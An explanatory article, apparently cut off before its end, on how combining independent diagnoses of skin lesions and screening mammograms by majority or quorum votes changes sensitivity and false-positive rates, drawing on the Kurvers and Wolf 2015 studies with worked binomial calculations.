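# Pooling independent readings of skin lesions and mammograms: how much accuracy is gained, and what it suggests for panels that rate AI outputs

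## How separate readings are combined, and why voting can reduce both kinds of error

Two competent doctors can look at the same medical image and disagree about the diagnosis. Several groups of researchers have studied what happens when doctors judge an image separately and a fixed voting rule combines their judgments into one decision. Much of the evidence comes from two tasks. In one, dermatologists look at a picture of a skin lesion and decide whether it is malignant. In the other, radiologists look at a screening mammogram, a breast X-ray of a woman with no symptoms, and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Both are yes-or-no decisions, and to "flag" a case means to answer yes.

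A *reading* is one professional's judgment of one image, made without seeing anyone else's. Researchers score readings against a *reference standard*, which is whatever they count as the true answer. For a skin lesion, this is usually a pathologist's report on biopsied tissue. For a mammogram, it may also be a biopsy result or, if the woman never had a biopsy, a follow-up period in which no cancer was found.

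A reader can miss a cancer or flag a case that has none. *Sensitivity*, or the true-positive rate, is the share of cancers that the reader flags. *Specificity* is the share of cancer-free cases that the reader does not flag, and the *false-positive rate* is the share that the reader does flag, or one minus specificity. It is useful to report sensitivity and specificity separately because a single overall percentage can be misleading. If one woman in a hundred has cancer, a reader who never flags anyone is right 99% of the time but misses every cancer.

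When a single reader improves one of the two rates by flagging more or fewer images, the other gets worse. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, describe this trade-off as one of the fundamental constraints on a single radiologist. Some cancers and some harmless tissue look alike, so a reader has to choose how suspicious an image must look before flagging it. A lower threshold catches more cancers but sends more healthy women for tests, and a higher one does the reverse. To improve both rates at once, a reader has to get better at telling cancer from harmless tissue, which is slow and expensive.

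Voting is another way to improve both. Under the simplest scheme, the *majority rule*, the panel flags a case when more than half of its members do. Under the more general *quorum rule*, the panel flags a case when the share of members who flag it reaches a threshold set beforehand, which need not be one half. For example, recalling a woman if any reader is worried uses a very low threshold, while recalling her only if every reader is worried uses the highest possible one. Under both rules, members answer separately, without discussing the case.

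Because the members never talk, researchers can estimate a panel's accuracy without assembling it. They can use a *virtual group*, a panel that a computer forms from existing readings, as Wolf and colleagues did. The computer picks radiologists at random from a larger pool, looks up what each decided about a given mammogram, applies the rule and compares the result with the reference standard. It then picks another set and repeats the process a few thousand times, until the average is steady.

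### Three readers, worked through

Suppose three readers look at the same image, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. The sensitivity is plausible for mammography, since Wolf and colleagues quote an estimate from a US National Cancer Institute fact sheet that screening mammograms miss about 20% of the breast cancers present at the time. Suppose also that, among cases with the same true status, one reader's error does not make another's more or less likely.

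When an image shows a cancer, all three readers flag it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two flag it with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, since any one of the three could be the reader who misses it. The majority rule needs at least two flags, so the panel catches the cancer with probability 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. When an image shows no cancer, each reader flags it with probability 0.2. All three then flag it with probability 0.008 and exactly two with probability 0.096, so the panel raises a false alarm with probability 0.104. Compared with a single reader, the panel raises sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.896 and roughly halves the false-positive rate.

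The general formula is the upper tail of the binomial distribution. If *n* readers each flag a case with probability *r*, and the panel needs at least *k* flags, then

$$P(\text{panel flags}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, r^{j}\,(1-r)^{n-j}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which *j* of the *n* readers flag. The formula gives the panel's sensitivity when *r* is the readers' sensitivity, and the panel's false-positive rate when *r* is their false-positive rate. The table gives both panel rates for every rule that three readers can follow, then applies them to 1,000 imaginary women, 10 of whom have cancer.

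| Rule | Flags needed | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Cancers found, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | – | 0.800 | 0.200 | 8.0 | 198 |
| Any single flag | 1 of 3 | 0.992 | 0.488 | 9.9 | 483 |
| Majority | 2 of 3 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 9.0 | 103 |
| Unanimity | 3 of 3 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 5.1 | 8 |

The any-flag rule only makes the panel more likely to flag a case than its members are, and the unanimity rule only makes it less likely. The majority rule is the only one that beats the single reader in both columns, because the other readers can outvote a lone mistake in either direction.

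In the standard textbook model, a single reader cannot match the panel by shifting the cut-off. The model assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve among healthy cases and another of the same width, shifted upwards, among cancers. A reader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20 could reach the panel's sensitivity of 0.896 only by accepting a false-positive rate of about 0.34. Lowering the false-positive rate to the panel's 0.104 would reduce the reader's sensitivity to about 0.66. Five such readers under the majority rule do better still, with a sensitivity of 0.942 and a false-positive rate of 0.058.

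### Where the threshold has to lie

In 2013, Max Wolf and colleagues published a general condition under which voting reduces both false positives and false negatives. Their paper was about animals that live in groups and must decide whether a predator is near. In their model, each member makes a private yes-or-no judgment, learns what share of the others said yes, and gives a final yes only if that share reaches a quorum threshold. Both error rates fall when the threshold lies between the members' false-positive rate and their true-positive rate.

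Olson (2013), in *Bigger groups make better decisions*, rebuilt the model in code and described a case with weak members, who say yes to 60% of real predators and 30% of false ones. A group of 65 such members gets nearly everything right. With a threshold of 45% yes votes, the binomial formula gives the group a sensitivity of about 0.99 and a false-positive rate below 0.01. Olson also found that if the threshold is outside the range between the members' two rates, adding members can make the group less accurate. Wolf and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people had to spot a predator in a picture, and by Olson's account, each group's threshold fell between its two rates.

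The reason is easiest to see with a huge panel. If 1,000 readers each flag 60% of cancers and 30% of healthy cases, then about 600 hands go up for a cancer and about 300 for a healthy case. Chance moves these counts around a little, but hardly ever by a hundred. A line at 450 hands therefore separates the two kinds of case almost perfectly. A line at 700 hands would miss practically every cancer, and a line at 200 would flag practically every healthy woman. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, write the condition as

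$$1 - a_{-} < q < a_{+}$$

where *q* is the threshold, *a*₊ is the probability that a member is right when the condition is present (sensitivity) and *a*₋ the probability that a member is right when it is absent (specificity).

They argue for this only for sufficiently large groups. A threshold of one third lies between 0.20 and 0.80, but with three readers it means that a single flag is enough, which raises the false-positive rate, as the table shows. Even larger panels need many members before a low threshold reduces false positives. With the same 0.80 and 0.20 readers and a threshold of 30%, ten readers (three flags needed) have a false-positive rate of 0.322, worse than one reader alone. Twenty readers (six flags) do about as well as one, at 0.196, and fifty (fifteen flags) reach 0.061. So for small panels the inequality suggests which thresholds to try, but the binomial formula is still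 needed to check them for the actual number of members. Marshall and colleagues similarly remark that smaller groups would benefit more if the best quorum were chosen for the given group, instead of any quorum inside the interval.

### Condorcet's theorem and its hidden assumption

The older and better-known argument for voting comes from the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, summarise his 1785 proposal that a majority of independent, fallible but not wholly uninformed voters comes close to perfect accuracy if there are enough of them. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013) sets out the modern jury theorem in two parts. A larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority decision, and the probability of a correct decision tends to one as the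 group grows without limit. Both parts need voters who are right more than half the time. If they are right less than half the time, the majority of a large group is almost surely wrong.

People commonly draw two lessons from this: pool judgments only if the individuals are better than a coin toss, and pool them by majority. Marshall and colleagues reject both. Their objection is that Condorcet gave each voter a single accuracy, *a*, and so allowed for one kind of error, while a diagnosis allows for two. If a share *p* of cases are positive, a reader's overall accuracy is really an average,

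$$a = p\,a_{+} + (1-p)\,a_{-}$$

and the theorem applies cleanly only when *a*₊ and *a*₋ are equal, since *p* then drops out.

If three independent readers each flag a given kind of case at rate *r*, their majority flags it at rate 3*r*² − 2*r*³. The change, 3*r*² − 2*r*³ − *r*, factorises as *r*(1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1), which is positive when *r* is above one half and negative when it is below. Majority voting therefore strengthens whichever tendency the readers already have on that kind of case. It catches more cancers if readers flag more than half of them, and it reduces false alarms if readers flag fewer than half of healthy cases. Good average accuracy across all cases does not guarantee that either condition holds.

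Reluctant readers who flag 40% of cancers and only 5% of healthy cases are right 67.5% of the time when half the cases are cancers. Although they seem to meet Condorcet's condition, a majority vote of nine such readers finds only 27% of the cancers, fewer than each finds alone. Their flags carry a lot of information, since a flag is eight times as likely on a cancer as on a healthy case, but the majority rule discards it. If three flags out of nine are enough, the panel finds 77% of the cancers and raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of healthy cases, so both rates are better than a single reader's.

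Marshall and colleagues simulated the opposite problem, in which majority voting produces too many false positives. In one scenario, 70% of cases are positive and the two kinds of error are equally bad. An individual then does best by flagging freely, which in their model means flagging 91% of the positives and 64% of the negatives and being right about 75% of the time. A large panel of such individuals deciding by majority vote flags every case and is right only 70% of the time, less often than a single member. If the panel instead flags a case only when at least 75% of its members do, a threshold between the two flagging rates, its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

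They also give a case that contradicts the other lesson, that people who are usually wrong should not pool at all. Here false alarms cost ten times as much as misses, again with 70% of cases positive. Individuals who weigh the costs correctly catch about 17% of the positives, flag under 3% of the negatives, and are right only about 41% of the time. By Condorcet's theorem, a group's accuracy should fall towards zero as it grows. The accuracy of a majority vote instead settles at 30%, because the group never flags and is right only about the negatives. With a quorum of 3.5%, large groups approach perfect accuracy.

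### When to ask for fewer votes than half, or more

Marshall and colleagues conclude from this that a panel should typically use a threshold below one half when the condition is rare or false alarms are worse than misses, and above one half when the condition is common or misses are worse. Most people would guess the reverse, and would ask for more votes before acting if false alarms were worse.

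This is because the readers in this analysis, in setting their own cut-offs, have already allowed for how rare the condition is and how serious each kind of error is. A reader who knows that false alarms are serious flags only the most obvious cases, so sensitivity falls, perhaps below one half. Requiring a majority then applies the same caution a second time, which the lower threshold corrects.

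If readers do not adjust to costs and rarity, it is right to require more votes when a disease is rarer, as intuition suggests. If each reader always flags 80% of cancers and 20% of healthy patients, each flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 4 (0.80/0.20), and each reader who does not flag divides them by 4. Where one woman in a hundred has cancer, the chance of cancer is about 4% after two flags out of three and about 39% after three. Where half the patients have cancer, it is 80% after two flags out of three. Someone who wants to act at a 10% chance would need all three votes in the first setting and one in the second. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan solved this problem for committees in general in 1997. Marshall and colleagues say this work came closest to anticipating their own results, but note that it treats readers' error rates as unconnected with costs and rarity.

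The answer for a given panel therefore depends on where its members set their cut-offs, which should be measured. The radiologists whom Wolf and colleagues studied had an average sensitivity of 0.762 and an average false-positive rate of 0.336. One half lies between those numbers, so a simple majority vote should reduce both kinds of error for them. Wolf and colleagues explain that lowering the voting threshold increases sensitivity further but reduces false positives less, and raising it does the reverse. To choose a threshold sensibly, organisers need to estimate their readers' average rates, which the majority rule does not require.

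### The assumption of independent errors

All of these figures depend on multiplying probabilities. If each reader misses 20% of cancers, two given readers will both miss 4% only if their errors are independent. Here, independence means that once the true status of a case is known, nothing more can be learned about one reader's answer from another's. Independent readers can still agree often. If half the cases are cancers and each reader flags 80% of cancers and 20% of other cases, the second reader will flag 68% of the cases the first one flagged, against 50% of cases overall, because most of the cases the first reader flagged are cancers. Among cancers alone, the second reader flags 80% whether or not the first one did.

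If instead all three readers miss exactly the same cancers, the chance that they all miss a given cancer is 20%. No voting rule can then detect more cancers than a single reader would, even though the panel costs three times as much.

Kao and Couzin (2014) note in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* that earlier work on the wisdom of crowds took independence for granted. Marshall and colleagues make the same assumption to keep their model tractable. They allow that errors may be correlated in many situations, but add that people who look at the same thing can still count as independent if the noise is in their own perception. That defence is weaker for medical images, where something in the picture itself may make a cancer hard for everyone to see. Wolf and colleagues require only that errors be fairly rare and not perfectly correlated.

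According to the binomial formula, a majority vote of five interchangeable and fully independent readers with those radiologists' average rates would have a sensitivity of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of 0.21. Real readers' errors are correlated, so these figures are better taken as an upper limit on the accuracy of a five-reader majority than as a forecast.

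## Skin lesions: 122 professionals and 16,029 evaluations (2015)

Ralf Kurvers, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, and four colleagues tested voting on real diagnoses of skin lesions in a 2015 paper in *JAMA Dermatology*. They used two existing data sets, in which 122 medical professionals had made 16,029 evaluations over the internet. They formed virtual groups of these professionals and compared the groups' votes with the pathology report on each lesion.

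### Where the readings came from

The first set comes from the Consensus Net Meeting on Dermoscopy, held from July to October 2000. Dermoscopy means examining a skin lesion through a lighted magnifier that shows structures under the surface. The organisers invited 51 experienced dermoscopists and 40 took part, mostly from Europe and the United States. Each judged the same 108 images, giving 4,320 readings.

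In 2003, Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues, in *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, described the procedure and the individual results. A reader first decided whether a lesion was melanocytic, meaning that it came from the pigment cells that give rise to both moles and melanomas. If it was, the reader then judged it benign or a melanoma, using four published methods:

- Pattern analysis, which relies on the lesion's overall pattern and on local features such as the pigment network.
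- The ABCD rule, which scores asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures.
- The Menzies method, which looks at symmetry, the number of colours and a list of features that suggest melanoma.
- The seven-point checklist, which covers seven warning signs, such as irregular streaks.

Pattern analysis worked best, with an average sensitivity of 83.7% and a specificity of 83.4%. The other three methods had similar sensitivity, but their specificity was 12 to 13 points lower, so their false-positive rates were roughly 29% to 30%. Of the 40 readers, 21 usually used pattern analysis, so practice may explain part of its lead.

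The second set dates from February 2003 to January 2004 and has a more mixed group of readers. After a short online tutorial, at least 150 people judged up to 165 lesions (116 benign and 49 malignant). They used a simpler three-point checklist covering asymmetry, an atypical pigment network and blue-white structures. Kurvers's team kept the 82 people who had judged at least 110 lesions. Sixty of them were dermatologists, and the rest included general practitioners and medical students. Subtracting the first set from the total leaves 11,709 readings, or about 143 per person.

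Kurvers's team applied both the majority rule and the quorum rule to the virtual groups.

### Three readers against one

With pattern analysis, the average single reader in the first set had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 0.17. Groups of three, voting by majority, had a sensitivity of 0.91 and a false-positive rate of 0.14. In the bell-curve model, a single reader who flagged more lesions until sensitivity reached 0.91 would have a false-positive rate of about 0.29.

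The binomial formula gives the result for three readers with the same average rates but independent errors.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Melanomas missed, per 100 | False alarms, per 100 benign lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, on average | 0.83 | 0.17 | 17 | 17 |
| Majority of three, from the study | 0.91 | 0.14 | 9 | 14 |
| Majority of three, if errors were independent | 0.92 | 0.08 | 8 | 8 |

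The last row is a calculation from the published averages, not a result of the study. The real groups came close to it on melanomas, but on benign lesions they achieved only about a third of the possible improvement, so the readers seem to have raised false alarms on many of the same lesions.

Differences in skill between readers cannot explain the gap. If a computer draws three readers at random and their errors are independent, the average result depends only on the pool's average rates, however much individuals vary. The gap has to come from differences between lesions. Suppose that, of every 100 benign lesions, 27 were each misjudged by half of the readers and the other 73 were each misjudged by one reader in twenty. The average reader would raise 17 false alarms, but a majority of three would raise 14, as in the study. The true spread is surely less tidy, and many other patterns would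 give the same two numbers.

The agreement between readers in the first set also suggests shared errors. Argenziano and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.55 for pattern analysis, on a scale where 0 means readers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agree. Two readers with independent errors and the average rates above would have a kappa of at most about 0.45, whatever the share of melanomas. This comparison is rough because the published kappa covers all 108 lesions, including the non-melanocytic ones, on which agreement may be easier.

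Some of this also came from the test's design. The organisers planned to include both textbook examples and lesions that were hard to judge by dermoscopy, and mistakes concentrate on the hard ones. A set of more uniform difficulty might have given results closer to independence.

### Larger groups and the best reader

In both data sets, groups of three or more beat the average individual on both rates, under either rule, and the improvement grew with group size. Readers in the second set had less room to improve on cancers. The organisers of that exercise reported an average sensitivity of 91.0% and a specificity of 71.9% for all participants, and even those with no experience of dermoscopy had a sensitivity of 86.7%. If these averages also held for the 82 readers whom Kurvers's team kept, three of them with independent errors would reach a sensitivity of about 98% and a false-alarm rate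 of about 19% under the majority rule. Most of the possible gain was therefore in false alarms, where the first set improved least.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release, *Combining Dermatologists’ Opinions Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Skin Cancer*, makes two stronger claims. (It gives the number of professionals as 102, apparently a slip, since 40 and 82 make 122.) The first is that three opinions were enough to outperform the best individual. In the detailed results, three readers beat the *average* individual under both rules, but the majority rule beat the best individual only in some comparisons. The quorum rule did better against the best individual. With a well-chosen threshold, it could give higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms, although with some diagnostic methods only sensitivity improved, while false alarms stayed about level or rose slightly.

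The best of 40 readers is a hard benchmark to beat, because the top scorer on 108 images is probably lucky as well as skilled. A clinic also can't be sure in advance who its best reader is. In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) later argued from skin and breast readings that how often a group beats its best member depends heavily on how similar the members are in accuracy.

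The institute also claims that accuracy stabilised at a group size of around ten, which is plausible. If nine readers made independent errors and each had the average sensitivity and false-positive rate for pattern analysis, their majority vote would have a sensitivity of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, leaving almost nothing for a tenth reader to add. Accuracy also levels off when readers' errors are correlated, but at a higher false-positive rate. As a group drawn from the 40 dermoscopists grows, its majority vote approaches the vote of all 40, so any benign lesion that most of them misread remains a false alarm.

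Argenziano and colleagues had already calculated part of that end point by taking the majority diagnosis as a single "consensus diagnosis". Its sensitivity was 100% with pattern analysis and 96.3% with each of the other methods. With pattern analysis, then, each melanoma was recognised by more than half of the readers, so a larger majority panel can only improve sensitivity. This fits the near-independent result for groups of three.

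These percentages rest on few cancers. A sensitivity of 96.3% equals 26 out of 27, so the set probably contained 27 melanomas. If so, the rise from 0.83 to 0.91 amounts to about two more melanomas found. Forty readers can form 9,880 groups of three, but all of those groups judge the same melanomas, so drawing more groups does not make the estimate more reliable for other patients. A panel that missed one melanoma in ten on average would still catch all 27 about 6% of the time.

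### Selected images and what readers would have done

The lesions were not a representative sample of those seen in clinics. For the first set, the plan was to have a professional photographer check every image and to keep only those of excellent quality. Lesions had to measure less than 14 by 10 millimetres so that the whole surface was visible. Kurvers's results therefore do not cover the blurred photographs and large lesions that are part of ordinary practice. Readers also trained on 20 cases with immediate feedback before they saw the 108 test images.

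Doctors had also found every lesion in the first set suspicious enough to cut out. The study needed tissue for the pathology reports, but this requirement excluded the many moles that a dermatologist dismisses at a glance. Readers would probably raise fewer false alarms on those. Cancers made up 30% of the second set, a far higher share than among ordinary patients. In a clinic, the same readers might set different cut-offs, which would change their two rates.

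Readers working from a screen cannot touch a lesion, question the patient or compare the lesion with the patient's other moles. But they may have had some history in the first set, because the plan for the electronic data sheet included clinical information such as the patient's age, family history of melanoma and any recent change in the lesion.

Argenziano and colleagues also asked their readers what they would do with each lesion. On average, the readers would have removed 94.8% of the melanomas and followed up another 4.4%. Readers often wanted to remove melanomas they had labelled benign, so most of the misses in the table above would probably still have led to further care. But this caution would also have led them to remove 53.6% of the benign lesions, since they judged that only 46.4% did not need excision.

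Majority voting suits the diagnoses because one reader alone calls 17% of benign lesions and 83% of melanomas melanoma, and these rates fall on either side of one half. It does not suit decisions to remove a lesion, because one reader would remove more than half of both groups, 53.6% of benign lesions and 94.8% of melanomas. Three independent readers voting by majority would remove about 55% of benign lesions, slightly more than one reader alone. A panel of five that required four votes would remove about 24% of benign lesions and 98% of melanomas. Real readers would gain less than this calculation suggests, because their errors overlap. Still, the same readers looking at the same images need a different voting rule for removing lesions than for diagnosing melanoma.

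Pooling also takes time, because physicians would have to assess lesions from their colleagues' patients as well as their own. The institute's press release acknowledges this and suggests that online platforms could keep the work manageable. The paper suggests that pooling might reduce deaths from skin cancer, but the study measured only diagnoses made from images.

### How reliable is the pathologist's answer?

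All of these rates are measured against the pathology report, which is taken as the truth. But pathologists also disagree, and the best recent measurement of this disagreement comes from Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*. They collected 792 suspected melanomas from eight German university hospitals. Eight expert pathologists, with a median of 34 years' experience, separately examined digital slides of each lesion along with clinical information, and classified it as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, benign mole or something else.

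All eight pathologists agreed on 424 lesions (53.5%), and five to seven agreed on another 296 (37.4%). On the remaining 72 (9.1%) no diagnosis had a majority, and the most experienced pathologist decided. Agreement was weakest on early disease. The panel was unanimous on only 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas. It reached no majority on a third of the invasive melanomas at most one millimetre thick, compared with under 3.5% of thicker ones.

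Unanimity among eight people is a strict test, and some of the disagreement was about whether a melanoma had become invasive, which doesn't matter if the question is only whether a lesion is melanoma. The panel overturned the local pathologist's original diagnosis in 118 cases (14.9%), a more relevant figure for pooling studies. Based on Haggenmüller and colleagues' counts, between 56 and 60 of these changes were from melanoma to another diagnosis or the reverse, a little over 7% of all lesions. If the panel was right each time, a reader with perfect judgment would still have disagreed with the original reports about whether a lesion was melanoma in about one case in fourteen.

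Errors of this kind can also make dermatologists appear to share false alarms. If a pathologist mistakes a melanoma for a mole, every dermatologist who recognises the melanoma is scored as raising a false alarm on the same image, and a larger panel is more likely to be marked wrong.

That is less of a worry for the first data set, because the organisers planned to have a panel of pathologists review every case and to drop any lesion whose diagnosis was in doubt. But dropping these lesions probably made the test easier. In *Dermoscopic and histopathologic diagnosis of equivocal melanocytic skin lesions* (2002), eight dermoscopists and eight pathologists examined 107 lesions that doctors had removed because they looked ambiguous. At least one pathologist dissented from the others in 16.7% of the cases where the dermoscopists all agreed, and in 35.6% of the cases where they disagreed. Removing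 the lesions that divide pathologists therefore also tends to remove those that divide dermoscopists, which are the ones where a vote can change the outcome. It is hard to say whether voting would have helped more or less on the dropped lesions, since they have no agreed diagnosis to score the votes against.

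## Mammograms: 101 radiologists and 16,813 interpretations (2015)

Mammography studies depend less on pathologists, because follow-up shows which women stayed free of cancer. Wolf and colleagues used follow-up in their 2015 *PLoS ONE* paper. They had 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 US radiologists, an average of 92 per mammogram, and calculated what groups of up to 15 radiologists would have decided by vote.

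### The test images

The radiologists made these readings for a trial of training methods, not for a study of voting. *Association Between Time Spent Interpreting, Level of Confidence and Accuracy* (Carney, Bogart and colleagues, 2012) describes the first stage, which used screening mammograms of women aged 40 to 69 from six US registries. A woman counted as a cancer case if she was diagnosed with cancer within 12 months of the mammogram, and as cancer-free if she went at least two years without a diagnosis. The radiologists read the images on a computer, often at home, and could compare them with the woman's previous mammogram before deciding whether to recall her.

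Each radiologist read one of four sets of 109 cases. Two sets contained 15 cancers each and the other two contained 30. Some radiologists then worked through a teaching DVD or attended a one-day seminar. For the second stage, described in *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014) gave the radiologists another 110 cases, including 15 cancers.

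Between 14% and 28% of the women in each set therefore had cancer. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) used a trimmed version of the data, with 155 mammograms that all 101 radiologists had read, 27 of them (17%) from women with cancer. The share was probably higher among Wolf's 182 mammograms. The first-stage cases came from 36 women with cancer and 94 without, so if the 182 include all the first- and second-stage cases, between 36 and 51 of them (20% to 28%) were cancers. In real screening the share is about 0.5%, based on the figure of 99.5% normal cases in *Global Radiomic Features from Mammography for Predicting Difficult-To-Interpret Normal Cases*.

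The healthy cases were also harder than usual. Carney and colleagues sampled mammograms partly based on the original radiologist's decision, so that the sets would include missed cancers and false alarms. Three experts who reviewed the 110 second-stage cases thought 29 of the women should be recalled. Since only 15 had cancer, even the experts would have recalled at least 14 of the 95 healthy women, or 15%.

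### Majority, quorum and weighted quorum

Wolf's team drew radiologists at random from the pool of 101 and combined their decisions by three rules.

| Rule | The panel recalls a woman when | What organisers must know about the readers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | More than half of the readers flag her mammogram | Nothing |
| Quorum | The share of readers who flag it reaches a threshold | Their average sensitivity and false-positive rate |
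| Weighted quorum | The same, but better readers' votes count for more | Each reader's accuracy as well |

The majority rule has nothing to tune, so the team applied it directly to the mammograms, using only odd group sizes to avoid ties. For the quorum rule, the team randomly split the mammograms into equal training and validation sets. It set the threshold midway between the group's average sensitivity and false-positive rate on the training set, then scored the rule on the validation set. Scoring the threshold on the same cases used to set it would make it look better than it is. The team repeated the procedure 2,500 times for each rule and group size, with a new split each time, and averaged the results.

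The weighted quorum rule also uses the training half to estimate how good each reader is. Reader *i*, with accuracy *p*ᵢ, gets a vote of weight

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A radiologist who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one who is right 65% of the time gets 0.62, so the first one's vote counts more than twice as much. A radiologist who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero.

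Under all three rules, sensitivity rose and the false-positive rate fell as groups grew. The weighted quorum rule was slightly more accurate overall than the plain quorum rule, which was more accurate than the majority rule. The weighted quorum rule also had the lowest false-positive rate and the majority rule the highest, but the majority rule caught more cancers than either quorum rule.

With the pool's average rates of 0.762 and 0.336, the quorum rule's midway threshold is 0.549, so the quorum and majority rules require the same number of flags in every odd-sized group of up to nine readers. A group of five, for example, needs three flags under either rule. At eleven readers, the quorum rule requires seven flags and the majority rule six. In these smaller groups, the rules differ only when the readers' rates are far enough from the average to change the number of flags needed. For example,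 a threshold above 0.6 means that a group of five needs four flags. Requiring an extra flag gives fewer false alarms but also finds fewer cancers, which fits the pattern that Wolf and colleagues report.

The ranking by overall accuracy isn't very informative, though. In the trimmed set of 155 mammograms, 128 of the women were healthy, so a reader who never recalled anyone would be right 83% of the time. A radiologist with average sensitivity and specificity would be right about 68% of the time. Overall accuracy on such a set, and any weights calculated from it, mostly reflect how seldom a reader recalls healthy women.

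### Trading one gain for the other

The binomial formula shows how the threshold shifts the balance for five readers with the radiologists' average rates, if their errors were independent.

| Flags needed, of 5 | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.871 |
| 2 | 0.987 | 0.544 |
| 3 (majority) | 0.909 | 0.214 |
| 4 | 0.658 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.257 | 0.004 |

As with three readers, only the majority rule beats the single reader on both rates. Requiring two flags instead of three would find a few more cancers but recall over half of the healthy women.

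Wolf and colleagues traced the same trade-off on the real readings by running panels of 15 through fixed thresholds from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05, and plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate. They then used the training half to choose a threshold for a stated goal and tested it on the validation half. When the goal was to find more cancers than a single reader does without recalling more healthy women, five radiologists reached a sensitivity of 0.861, against 0.762 for one. When the goal was to recall fewer healthy women without missing more cancers, five radiologists had a false-positive rate of 0.226, against 0.336 for one.

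In the bell-curve model, an average radiologist reading alone would have to recall about 48% of healthy women to reach a sensitivity of 0.861. At a false-positive rate of 0.226, the same radiologist would find about 65% of the cancers.

Still, the gain is much smaller than it would be if readers' errors were independent. In the table above, a majority of five improves both rates at once by more than the real panels improved either one alone. If independent panels required two flags in some cases and three in others, so that their false-positive rate stayed at 0.336, their sensitivity would be about 0.94. If they instead mixed three and four flags to hold sensitivity at 0.762, their false-positive rate would be about 0.12. The real panels achieved a little over half of that gain in sensitivity and half of that cut in false positives.

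Some of the shortfall probably comes from cancers that nearly everyone overlooks. Carney's experts labelled a cancer "subtle" if they thought fewer than a quarter of community radiologists would spot it, and 30% of the cancers in two of the four first-stage sets were subtle. If 20% of radiologists flag a cancer, a majority of five finds it only 6% of the time.

Shared errors also explain why the gains flatten at around nine readers. Wolf and colleagues found that each extra radiologist after that made only a marginal difference. If errors were independent, the false-positive rate of a majority panel would still fall from 0.15 with nine readers to 0.09 with fifteen.

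### What this means for 1,000 women

Suppose 1,000 women are screened and five have cancer, which is about the usual share. The table applies the study's rates to these women and includes the independent case for comparison.

| Who decides | Cancers found, of 5 | Healthy women recalled, of 995 |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 3.8 | 334 |
| Five, threshold set to find more cancers | 4.3 | 334 |
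| Five, threshold set to recall fewer healthy women | 3.8 | 225 |
| Majority of five, if errors were independent | 4.5 | 213 |

Panels of five can find one more cancer for every 2,000 women or so. Each woman's mammogram needs four extra readings, so finding that cancer takes about 8,000 extra readings. If the panel aims for fewer false alarms instead, 4,000 extra readings spare 109 healthy women a recall, or one woman for every 37 readings. The better use of radiologists' time depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary recall, which the voting data don't measure.

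The recall numbers are too high to use as a forecast, because radiologists recall far more women on test sets like this one than in practice. *Global Radiomic Features* quotes false-positive rates for mammography of up to 16%. At that rate, one reader would recall 159 healthy women, not 334. Test sets other than Wolf's have also produced high rates. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read 200 mammograms and had a false-positive rate of 36%, although more than half of those false positives were "probably benign" ratings that the researchers counted as positive.

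There are several likely reasons for this. Carney and colleagues deliberately included healthy women whose mammograms a radiologist had already misread. They also told the radiologists that cancer was more common in the test than in screening, though not how common. And a false alarm in the test didn't send anyone back to hospital. If radiologists are more cautious about recalling women in their own clinics, a panel there has fewer false alarms to remove. Their sensitivity may also be different there.

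Wolf's team also tuned the threshold for a third goal, the highest overall accuracy. This goal does not carry over to real screening, where recalling nobody is right 99.5% of the time. Tuning for accuracy there would raise the threshold until the panel missed most cancers.

As with the skin lesions, the sensitivity estimate rests on few patients. If the set contained 36 to 51 cancers, the rise in sensitivity from 0.762 to 0.861 means about four to five more cancers found.

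### Beating the best radiologist

The 2015 paper's most striking claim is its subtitle, "The Collective Outperforms the Best Radiologist". The researchers compared each group with its own best member reading alone. That benchmark gets harder to beat as groups grow, because a larger group is more likely to include a very good reader. Even so, groups using any of the three rules found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, on average, than their best member. According to the announcement from IGB, the freshwater ecology institute in Berlin where Wolf works, five readings were enough to achieve this.

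The "best radiologist" here means the best in a random group, not the best of all 101. The top member of a random group of five typically ranks around the 83rd percentile of the pool, and the top member of fifteen around the 94th. The comparison also averages over thousands of groups, so an excellent radiologist may still have beaten some of them, especially where, as Kurvers and colleagues argued in 2016, the members differed widely in accuracy.

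### Why it worked, and how to make it cheaper

Wolf and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gain, though they tested neither. One is that readers can outvote errors they do not share. The other is that radiologists differ in experience and in how well they handle particular kinds of case, and the voting rules can benefit from these differences.

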